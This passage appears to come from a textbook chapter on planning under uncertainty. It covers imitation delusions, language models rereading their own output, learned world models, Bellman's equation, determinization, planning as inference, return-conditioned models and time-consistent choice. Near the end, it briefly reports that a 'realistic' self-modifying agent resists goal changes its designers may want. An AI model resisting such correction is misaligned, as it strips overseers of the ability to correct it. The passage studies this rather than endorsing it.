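The expert has to be present during training because a fixed set of recordings can't supply the counterfactual signal. If the model opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably somewhere else that day. More recordings wouldn't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

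Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, corrected a model's delusion without an expert by retraining the model on its own attempts. The task was to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and only the experts in the training data knew the correct settings of the other five. The model therefore learned the delusion that whoever flips one of those five gets it right. After the researchers retrained the model with its failed attempts marked as failures, a measure of the delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. Retraining made the model's expectations more realistic without giving it the experts' knowledge.

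The problem disappears when the model has the same information as the expert. If the boxes are made of glass, θ is known before anyone chooses, and P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)). Good clues make the delusion rare but don't remove it. Suppose a label names the right box 99 per cent of the time and the expert is always right. The model will usually open the labelled box and assign probability 1 to success, when the real chance is 0.99. One time in a hundred it will open the other box and still assign probability 1 to success, when the real chance is 0.01.

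### Language models reading their own output

A language model writes a little at a time and rereads what it has written before continuing. Ortega and colleagues expected this to cause delusions. For example, a model that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu may continue as if its guess came from someone who had seen the menu.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its own earlier answer affects a language model. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer. Across all conditions, some of which included advice, the model changed its mind 32.5 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. With no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly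 accurate when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible. The first answer was a random draw from the model's own probabilities, so seeing it should have given the model no new information about the city. When the researchers swapped in wrong answers to a very easy question, the model usually corrected them, so it was not simply copying the answer it saw.

Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were in a model's history, the less accurate it was at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. One explanation is that wrong answers are evidence of a careless writer, so the model continues the text as a careless writer would.

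Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned, and that deleting the history also helped the other models. The reasoning models may therefore have avoided the error by ignoring their past output, without learning to treat it correctly.

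False statements in a model's reasoning can still do harm. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted one sentence into a model's reasoning about a grid puzzle. The sentence was worded as the model's own second thought and said that its second-choice move was correct. If the model had so far given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the move in the sentence. Even when that probability was 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time.

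Results from bandit problems are harder to interpret. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories in which one action was repeated many times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its reward, and the largest did so 14 per cent of the time. But the largest model settled on the best action it had found so far, and with ten levers it tried only about 65 per cent of them. This is not necessarily a delusion, because an agent can weigh its evidence correctly and still explore too little.

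*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on two levers with equal chances of reward. The models almost always tried the lever called X first, and early wins then kept them there. At one setting, Gemini chose X 61 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 points, close to the maximum possible. Most runs must therefore have stayed almost entirely with one lever. This didn't reduce the expected reward, since the levers were equally good, but the same habit would lose a lot of reward if the other lever were better. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments.

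### How accurate learned models are

Developers also use language models as transition models, which predict what happens next given a situation and an action. According to *From Word to World* (2025), a language model can learn an environment's dynamics from a few examples in its prompt or from further training on recorded interactions.

Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on *GlobeBench*, a set of 1,632 tasks that ask how an environment will respond to an action. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57 per cent right, and every model failed on the same 631 tasks. When models had to work out how an action on one object changed others that depended on it, their average success rate was 5.1 per cent. Predicting these indirect effects is the old ramification problem, which learning from huge amounts of text has not solved.

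Random effects pose a different difficulty because the correct prediction is a set of probabilities. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) found that larger models simulated events with two possible results more accurately, while smaller models did better with many possible results.

*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that developers often judge simulators by how closely their text matches the real text, which doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in both cases. When effects are random, exact matching also favors a simulator that always predicts the most likely result over one that has the right probabilities. For the coffee handover, a perfect simulator draws "delivered", "spilled" and "kept" with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so it matches the real result with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. A simulator that always predicts delivery matches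 it with probability 0.8, but a planner that relied on it would never prepare for a spill. The factual error signal, −log of the probability the simulator gave to what happened, avoids this problem because the true probabilities get the best score on average.

### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent that predicts badly when asked may still act on accurate knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, and that an outsider can recover them from its choices.

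The method is to offer the agent a choice of goals. Suppose the coffee robot will attempt 100 handovers, and its first move commits it to either "at most k deliveries" or "more than k deliveries". A competent robot picks the more likely goal. If we repeat this for every k, its choice switches at about k = 80, which shows that its policy reflects a delivery probability of about 0.8.

The agent doesn't need to be perfect. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

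√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, that is about 0.06. With n = 1,001, the same limit holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001, with the first values of n and δ, the error can be nearly five times as large as P, so a capable agent may know very little about unlikely accidents.

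The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes the agent doesn't randomise. Richens and colleagues tested the method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that violated the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. The method's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

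Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities of outcomes from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step, even if it always chooses optimally. For example, a robot that prefers a handover to using the desk would make the same choice whether the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.3 and 0.2.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see the whole state. The second extension is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true state, and an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes may not need to know the underlying world.

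All these proofs concern information that the policy contains. They don't show that the agent plans with a model or could describe one, so they are compatible with low scores on GlobeBench. They also leave some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous features influences the other, although Richens and Everitt showed earlier that it needs this knowledge to adapt to many changes in the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average one, recovers the probability of each result under each intervention but not what would have happened after a different act, so a robot could pass every test of this kind without knowing whether function A or function B describes its handovers.

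## Computing a plan when results are uncertain

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the usual model for choosing actions when the agent knows the transition probabilities. It consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a *reward* r(s, a), the utility the agent gets for performing action a in state s. The state must have the Markov property. The agent sees the state before each choice and wants the highest expected total reward.

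In a simple example, a factory machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine for one step earns 10, but the machine wears out with probability 0.2. Running a worn machine earns 4, and it stays worn. A repair costs 2, takes up the whole step and turns a worn machine into a good one with probability 0.9. Whether the owner should repair a worn machine or keep running it depends on how many steps are left.

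### Working backwards

Write Vₙ(s) for the highest expected total reward that the agent can get from state s with n steps left. With no steps left, this is 0. If the agent performs a, it gets r(s, a) at once and arrives in state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Because of the Markov property, what it can earn from then on depends only on s′ and on the number of steps left. It can also choose how to continue separately for each s′, so the best it can expect after arriving there is Vₙ₋₁(s′). Performing a is therefore worth

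Qₙ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states. The value of the state is the value of the best action in it:

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ Qₙ(s, a)

This is *Bellman's equation*, which Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. It assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step and that the environment responds only to the agent's acts. It can fail if the environment also responds to the agent's policy.

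To use the equation, we start at the last step and work backwards. With one step left, a good machine is worth 10 and a worn one is worth 4, since there is no time to benefit from a repair. With two steps left, running a worn machine twice earns 8, while repairing it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.4, so the owner should run it. A good machine is worth 18.8 with two steps left. With three steps left, running a worn machine is therefore worth 4 + 8 = 12 and repairing it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 18.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 15.72, so the owner should repair it.

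| Steps left | Good machine: run | Worn machine: run | Worn machine: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 26.64 | 12 | 15.72 |
| 4 | 34.46 | 19.72 | 23.55 |

If there is no last step, the total can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply the value of the next state by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that this is equivalent to assuming that the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step, after which no more rewards arrive. If the factory has a 0.1 chance of closing after each step, γ is 0.9. A good machine is then worth about 80.2 and a worn one about 69.2, and the owner should always repair a worn machine.

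The calculation goes through every state, every action and every next state. That is easy for a machine with two states, but an office robot with twenty yes/no features has about a million states, even if its transition model is compact. Most shortcuts researchers have tried avoid this work, and some do so by mishandling chance.

### Plans that branch

Because the table gives an action for each state, it can do better than a fixed list of steps. Suppose the machine is good and there are four steps left. The best list is to run it four times, which is worth 33.71. The best policy is to run it, then repair it if it has worn out after the first step, which is worth 34.46. The difference of about 0.74 comes from the 0.2 chance that the machine wears out in the first step, when a repair gains 3.72. A list that included this repair would waste a step whenever the machine was still good. According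 to artint.info, an agent that does not know what will happen should plan to react.

Reacting is harder if the agent can't see the state. Suppose the owner learns what the machine has earned only when all the steps are over, but can inspect the last part made in each step. The part has a flaw with probability 0.1 if the machine is good at that point and 0.5 if it is worn. The owner now needs a *belief*, a probability b(s) for each state. After an act a and an observation o, the new belief is

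b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts the next state from the act. The factor in front of it corrects the prediction using the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add to 1. As with the prize and the frog, the agent does not treat its own choice as evidence.

If the machine was certainly good and the owner runs it, the predicted probability that it is worn is 0.2. A flawed part raises this to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56, and a sound part lowers it to 0.12. With three steps left, a repair is worthwhile only if the probability of wear exceeds about 0.73, because repairing a good machine wastes a step. The owner should therefore not repair the machine after one flawed part, but should after a second in a row, which raises the probability to 0.90.

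The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so Bellman's equation still works with beliefs in place of states. Researchers call this a *partially observable* MDP, an idea that goes back to Karl Åström in 1965. Planning with beliefs automatically accounts for the benefit of an inspection, because a better-informed belief leads to better choices later. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even about a machine with two states.

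### Planning as if outcomes were certain

A planner can save computation by ignoring chance. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that removes all the probabilities from a problem and passes it to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. The program follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens, then runs FF again from the current state.

The first version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. In the machine example, it therefore assumes that good machines never wear out and repairs always work. With two steps left, repairing a worn machine then appears to be worth −2 + 10 = 8, the same as running it. The program might choose the repair, but that would lose only 0.6, and with three or four steps left it would choose correctly.

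FF-Replan was the surprise winner of the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, where most other entries took the probabilities into account. For a later version, Yoon and his co-authors turned every possible outcome into a separate action, so that FF could pick the outcome it needed. They did not enter this version in the 2006 competition, but when they ran it on the same problems, its success rate was higher than the official winner's in eight of the nine domains.

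These results partly reflect the choice of problems. Younes and colleagues, who reported on the 2004 competition, found that FF-Replan owed its lead to the block-stacking and box-delivery problems, which made up 14 of the 20. In those problems, a dropped block or a lost truck causes a short delay, and the planner can recover by replanning. On the other six problems, FF-Replan did much worse, and a planner that used the probabilities came first.

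In one of those problems, a car gets a flat tyre with probability 0.15 on every move and starts without a spare. The shortest route takes nine moves, so the car completes it with probability 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23. A longer route that passes several spares succeeds with probability 0.57. A program that assumes tyres never go flat has no reason to collect spares, so replanning after a flat comes too late.

In another problem, each block has a 0.3 probability of exploding when the robot puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. Unstacking seven blocks onto the table destroys the table with probability 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92. The best policy sets off dangerous blocks on top of blocks that aren't needed, and succeeds with probability 0.49. Using the probabilities did not guarantee success either. When Yoon and his co-authors later tried the version of FF-Replan that includes every outcome on this problem,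 it succeeded in some runs, while all the planners entered in 2004 had failed in every run.

In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux identified when replanning does worse than probabilistic planning. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an online summary of their paper, lists the conditions. The problem must have more than one way to reach the goal, the agent's choices must affect which way it takes, and there must be a dead end that the agent could make less likely without giving up on the goal. Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work, while climbing down takes fewer steps but carries a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. Both versions of FF-Replan choose to climb down, the first because it leaves out the fall as the less likely outcome, and the second because it treats the fall as a separate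 action that it can choose not to take.

A simple fix is to give each outcome a weight of −log of its probability, so that FF looks for the most probable route to the goal. A successful climb then adds −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to a plan's total weight, while calling for help adds nothing. This gives the right answer in the roof example but can fail when an act can reach the goal in several ways. Suppose one act reaches the goal in one way with probability 0.5, and another reaches it in three ways with probability 0.3 each. The second act succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the planner chooses the first because 0.5 is greater than 0.3.

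Another repair is to sample many possible futures, make the best plan for each as though the agent knew it in advance, and average the plans' values. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, found that this outperformed FF-Replan on many problems, but also gave cases where it fails. The method tends to overvalue actions that lead to a later guess. Suppose the agent can take 6 now or win 10 by calling a coin toss correctly. Because each plan is made knowing how the coin will land, the agent wins in every sampled future, and the method values the game at 10 instead of its true value of 5.

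Since then, most successful planners for problems of this kind have accounted for chance but considered only some of the possible outcomes. *LRTDP vs. UCT for Online Probabilistic Planning* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld) reports that four of the five planners in the 2011 competition used UCT, a search method that tries sequences of actions on randomly drawn outcomes and spends most of its trials on the promising sequences. One of the four, PROST, won in 2011 and 2014.

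Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024), in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, found that the old weakness remains. They tested PROST against GurobiPlan, which replaces every random quantity with its average and replans after each step. They scored each planner from 0, for doing no better than acting at random or doing nothing, to 1, for the best result of any planner they compared. With five seconds per decision, GurobiPlan scored 0.37 on a navigation problem with avoidable dead ends and 0.36 on a version of the tyre problem, while PROST scored 0.96 and 0.99. But on a problem about choosing university courses, where the planner has to reason back from the goal through a chain of prerequisites, GurobiPlan scored 0.79 and PROST only 0.38. Ignoring chance leaves much more computing time for such reasoning, which is worthwhile when the agent can recover from bad luck.

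### Asking which acts go with success

The other shortcut is to assume that things turned out well and ask what the agent probably did. This turns planning into *inference*, which means working out probable causes from evidence. Many fast methods exist for inference. Researchers have been developing this approach, called *planning as inference*, since the early 2000s.

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 6 or gamble on an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble has an expected value of 5, so the agent should take the 6. But an agent that chooses its actions by conditioning on a total reward of 10 will always gamble, because only the gamble can yield 10.

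In a common version of planning as inference, described by Levine, each step has an extra yes/no variable meaning "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. The exponential is convenient because multiplying these probabilities over several steps gives the exponential of the total reward. Rewards must not exceed 0 for exp(r) to be a probability, so we subtract 10 from each of ours. The sure option is then optimal with probability exp(−4) = 0.018, and the gamble with probability 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.5. Taking logarithms and adding back the 10 gives values of 6 for the sure option and about 9.3 for the gamble. If the agent was equally likely to choose either option beforehand, it gambles with probability 0.965.

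For longer problems, the same method gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′))

When each action has only one possible result, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the same right-hand side as Bellman's equation. When the result depends on chance, one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

The method fails because conditioning on success changes the probabilities of everything that contributes to success, including luck. Given that the gamble was "optimal", the probability that it paid 10 rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, so the agent plans as though it could influence the coin. An agent that expects to find the prize because experts always did makes a similar mistake, but about what it knows rather than what it can control.

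The repair is to fix the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. We then look for the policy whose results, under the true dynamics, come closest to the distribution that conditioning on success produced. Levine shows that this policy maximises the expected total reward plus the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how random they are. The formula for an action becomes

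Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

which is an ordinary average again. The sure option is worth 6 and the gamble 5. Because of the entropy term, the agent still randomises, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). It takes the sure 6 with probability exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(5)) = 0.73. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises this to 0.99995, so the remaining gambling is a matter of scale and not of false optimism.

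Someone might answer that the original method has a taste for risk and makes no mistake. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a number λ sets the attitude to risk:

F = (1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × total reward)]

The gamble is worth 9.3 with λ = 1, 6.2 with λ = 0.1 and 5.6 with λ = 0.05, so the agent switches from the gamble to the sure option between the last two. As λ approaches 0, the value approaches 5. With λ = −1 the agent is very cautious, and the gamble is worth only 0.7. If the rewards are amounts of money, one of these values of λ might describe a real person. But if they are utilities measured with gambles, as for the woman with the umbrella, a utility of 6 already means that the agent would exchange the sure option for a 60 per cent chance of 10 but not for a 50 per cent chance, so applying the exponential counts the agent's attitude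 to risk twice.

Even with the right attitude to risk, inference can produce the wrong kind of plan. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) finds that several standard kinds of inference agree when the dynamics involve no chance. When they do involve chance, the usual method of inferring a best sequence of actions produces only a fixed list of steps, so the plan can't include repairing the machine only if it wears out. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids both problems by inferring a whole policy and weighting each candidate by its expected return. This averages out luck before the weighting, so the gamble counts as 5. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), the usual methods are also limited when the agent can't see the state, because they have no principled way to seek information.

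### Sequence models that count on luck

Conditioning on success became popular again in 2021 with the Decision Transformer, a program built on the same kind of neural network as a language model. It learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given what has happened so far and the *return*, the total reward still to come. The user sets a high target return, and the program performs the action it predicts. It then reduces the target by the reward it received and repeats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller and simpler network does about as well on most standard tests of robot movement, which suggests that the program's performance comes mostly from conditioning on the return.

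Those tests involve little chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how conditioning on a desired return can fail when chance matters more. In its simplest example, the data come from an agent that chose equally often among three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third never gives exactly 1. The second action therefore accounts for a third of the episodes with a return of 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses it a third of the time and averages 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. More data would not help, because the model's statistics are already correct.

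Paster and his co-authors proved that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. A return of 10 fails this test in the earlier gamble, because it reveals how the coin landed. "The agent gambled" passes, because it reveals only what the agent did. Their program, ESPER, uses this result in three steps:

1. It sorts the recorded episodes into groups, and trains the sorting so that knowing an episode's group does not help to predict how the environment will respond.
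2. It replaces each episode's return with the average for its group.
3. It trains a model to predict actions from these averages.

With the sure 6 and the gamble, the groups would have averages of 6 and 5, and asking for 6 would produce the right choice. In the experiments, the best possible policy scored 1 on every task:

| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
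| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

CQL estimates the value of each action instead of conditioning on returns. It solved the gambling task but did worse than ESPER on the two harder ones. These results are averages over only three training runs, but most of the differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

More recent work clarifies when conditioning on success is safe. Štrupl (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, gives explicit estimates of how the behaviour of such methods depends on the transition probabilities. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if success is a yes/no event and the agent's only goal, then exactly imitating the successful episodes never lowers the chance of success,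 though it may raise it very little. With two levers that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, an agent that starts by pulling each equally often improves its chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

This result also shows how to treat the gamble. Suppose each episode counts as a success with a probability proportional to its return, so that a 10 always counts and a 0 never does. The sure option, which returns 6, then succeeds with probability 0.6 and the gamble with probability 0.5. An agent that chose equally between them and now imitates its successes will take the sure option with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.545, and its average return rises from 5.5 to 5.545. After ten rounds, it takes the sure option with probability 0.86. The fault therefore lies in the definition of success. Defining success as a return of exactly 10, or making its probability proportional to the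 exponential of the reward, makes success more likely under the gamble even though its average return is lower.

Developers often count only the episodes with the highest returns because the faithful method is slow. Russo illustrates the risk with an example of 100 levers. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but vary widely. A moderately high threshold selects the reliable lever and works much better than the faithful method. A very high threshold favours the variable levers, and the agent ends up performing worse than when it started.

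Language models raise the same issue, since developers commonly train them on their own successful answers. When a model writes text, each new word is added to what came before, so the transitions involve no chance. Chance does affect the transitions when the model uses tools or interacts with people, because it does not control their responses. For return-conditioned models, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses estimates of the expected value of actions to adjust the return that the model is asked for, which restores part of the calculation that conditioning was supposed to replace.

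### Whether a whole plan can be optimal

All these methods try to find, or at least approximate, the best plan. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that outside small, artificial problems, no best plan exists. He agrees that agents must choose plans rather than single acts. Suppose a truck would risk damage by carrying a ton of gold and a ton of silver together. Carrying both may be the best single trip, but making two separate trips is better still. He objects, however, that a plan can nearly always be extended. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is closer. Delivering to the second and then recharging the battery beats delivering to the first, but delivering to the first and then recharging beats that, and so on. If it is rational to adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, the robot should never adopt any.

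A plan for the agent's whole future could not be extended, but nobody could compute one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes/no features would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations. Pollock gives an example with 300 blocks on a table and a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes those with probability 0.1. It always removes the others. The agent has 300 chances to push, and between pushes it can pay $1 to look at the table. Modeled as a partially observable MDP, this problem has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ beliefs that the agent could reach. People immediately see that they should push each button once and not look.

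They can do so because the blocks don't affect each other. A first push is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53, while a blind second push at the same block is worth 0.045 × 100 − 2 = 2.5. We can calculate both values without listing the beliefs. The example is therefore a good argument against planners that treat every combination separately, but not against using expected value to measure a plan.

Pollock keeps expected value but applies it to a *master plan*, which merges all the plans that an agent has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent should change this plan whenever it finds a change that raises the plan's expected value, but it never has to show that the plan is the best possible. In the office example, recharging is either already in the master plan or available to the robot whichever office it chooses, so it no longer distorts the comparison.

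Planners with limited time already do something similar. They fix a list of features and a number of steps to look ahead, so that the problem has a best solution, and they plan again after each action. Gimelfarb and colleagues call this a *receding horizon*. A search method like UCT also examines only situations the agent might reach from its current one, and it can give an answer whenever time runs out. Pollock objected to such methods on the grounds that the best policy for a small problem may not be part of the best policy for a larger one.

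In the machine example, this can reduce the owner's earnings. An owner who always looks two steps ahead values running the worn machine at 8 and repairing it at 7.4, so the owner runs it. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the owner never repairs the machine and earns 4 per step forever. An owner who looks three steps ahead repairs the machine whenever it wears out and earns about 7.8 per step in the long run. A planner can often get the same benefit with less computation by giving a rough value to the state in which its calculation stops. If the owner who looks two steps ahead counts a good machine at the end as worth just 1 more than a worn one, repairing is worth 7.4 + 0.72 = 8.12, which is more than 8, so the owner repairs the machine.

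## Allowing for one's own later choices

The factory owner who always looks three steps ahead makes plans and then breaks them. If a good machine wears out in the first step, only two steps of the plan remain, too few for a repair to pay for itself, so the owner plans to keep running the worn machine. But when the machine does wear out, the owner looks three steps ahead again and repairs it.

A plan is *time-consistent* if the agent will still want to carry out its later steps when it reaches them. Everitt and colleagues attribute inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent has wrongly predicted its own actions. The factory owner's change of mind was an improvement, but others are disastrous. Suppose a prize is worth 10 today and gains 1 every day until the agent collects it. An agent that always considers only today and the next two days plans to collect the prize on the last of them.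 That last day moves one day later each time the agent plans, so it never collects the prize. An agent that always plans up to the same fixed day doesn't have this problem.

Discounting can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives, and must choose between 10 on day 5 and 15 on day 7. On day 0 these are worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 15/8 = 1.88, so it plans to wait for the 15. On day 5 they are worth 10 and 15/3 = 5, so it takes the 10. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, the later reward is always worth 15 × 0.9² / 10 = 1.215 times as much as the earlier one, so the agent never changes its mind. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that any discount based on delay, other than a constant factor, can lead to inconsistent policies. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids this by attaching the weights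 to dates instead of delays. If day 7 always counts half as much as day 5, the agent gets the same answer whichever day it does the calculation.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning

Even with a sensible discount, an agent may know that it will want something different later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ulysses, who has to sail past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that anyone who hears them wants to stay. He would most like to hear them and sail home free. Sailing home tied to the mast is humiliating, but he prefers it to spending his life on the island.

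A *naive* planner assumes it will make whatever later choices its plan requires, so it starts on the plan with the best outcome. A naive Ulysses leaves himself untied and never gets home. A *sophisticated* planner predicts what it will choose at each later point and treats those choices as facts about the world. A sophisticated Ulysses knows he will stay on the Sirens' island if he is free to, so he has himself tied to the mast because his only other option is to stay there.

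*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) applies the same distinction to procrastination. Suppose a chore takes 12 units of effort on Thursday, 18 on Friday and 27 on Saturday, when it is due, and the agent counts any effort it has to make today double. On Thursday the naive agent compares 24 now with 18 tomorrow and puts the chore off. On Friday it compares 36 with 27 and puts it off again, so it ends up spending 27 units. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that it would put the chore off on Friday, so it compares 24 with 27 and does the chore at once, spending 12 units.

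Sophistication limits the damage but doesn't produce the best plan. If the chore had arrived on Wednesday, when it cost only 8, the sophisticated agent would have compared 16 with 12 and waited, because it could rely on itself to do the chore on Thursday.

Agents that can rewrite their own goals face an extreme version of Ulysses's problem. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three kinds of agent. An "ignorant" agent doesn't consider that it might change. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the goals it will have then, so a hedonistic Ulysses might look forward to reaching the island because he will want to be there once he arrives. A "realistic" agent predicts its behaviour from its future goals but judges the results by its present ones. Only the realistic agent performs well, but it resists changes to its goals, including ones its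 designers may want to make.

*Resolute* planners choose the best plan at the outset and stick to it. Edward McClennen proposed this in 1990, mainly for people whose preferences violate the sure-thing principle, as in Allais's example. In one version of that example, 66 of the hundred tickets pay nothing under either option, and many people choose the gamble on $2,500. Suppose the organiser first announces whether the drawn ticket is one of those 66, and lets the player choose only if it isn't. The player then faces a certain $2,400 or a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and someone strongly attracted to certainty will take the $2,400. A naive player plans to gamble but then takes the $2,400. A sophisticated player knows this will happen and may pay to have the choice fixed beforehand. A resolute player gambles because that was the plan.

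Such conflicts don't arise for an agent that maximises expected utility, has stable utilities and updates its beliefs by conditioning. The value of its plan is an average over the situations it may reach, so a better choice in one situation always improves the whole plan. According to the encyclopedia, Peter Hammond showed that only an agent of this kind can count on carrying out whatever plan looks best at the start. He assumed that agents are sophisticated, and defenders of resolute choice reject that assumption.

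Their critics answer that choosing against one's preferences makes no sense. If the player values keeping to a plan, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the player then prefers to gamble after all. If the player can't depart from the plan, there was no later choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) takes a middle course by treating a person's present and future selves as players in a game. The selves make sophisticated choices if they don't cooperate, but they could cooperate to avoid any plan that is worse than another feasible plan whatever happens. The paper also expresses doubt that people can do what McClennen asks. A modeler should assume resolute behaviour only if something in the agent, such as a habit or a fixed program, will produce it.

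### What one could do and what one will do

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will find a weaker reviewer and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. She can write the review, but if she agrees, she won't. Should she agree?

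Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith, introduced this case in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the dispute that followed. *Possibilists* hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. *Actualists* hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would.

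Possibilism has the awkward result that she ought to agree now, even though agreeing will bring about the worst outcome. A friend who knew her would also advise her to decline. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a separate, conditional obligation to decline given that she won't write it. Fred Feldman answers the point about the friend's advice by comparing the reviewer to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right.

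Actualism seems to excuse people too easily, since the professor escapes a duty by being unreliable. Its simplest version also makes incompatible demands. She ought to decline because declining is better than agreeing, but she also ought to agree and write the review because that is better than declining. Goldman's solution was to count as options only what the agent would do if she wanted to now. The professor can agree now, but she can't now ensure that she will write the review, because she will put it off later whatever she intends today. "Agree and write the review" is therefore not one of her present options, just as "leave by the door" was not an option for the woman facing a jammed door.

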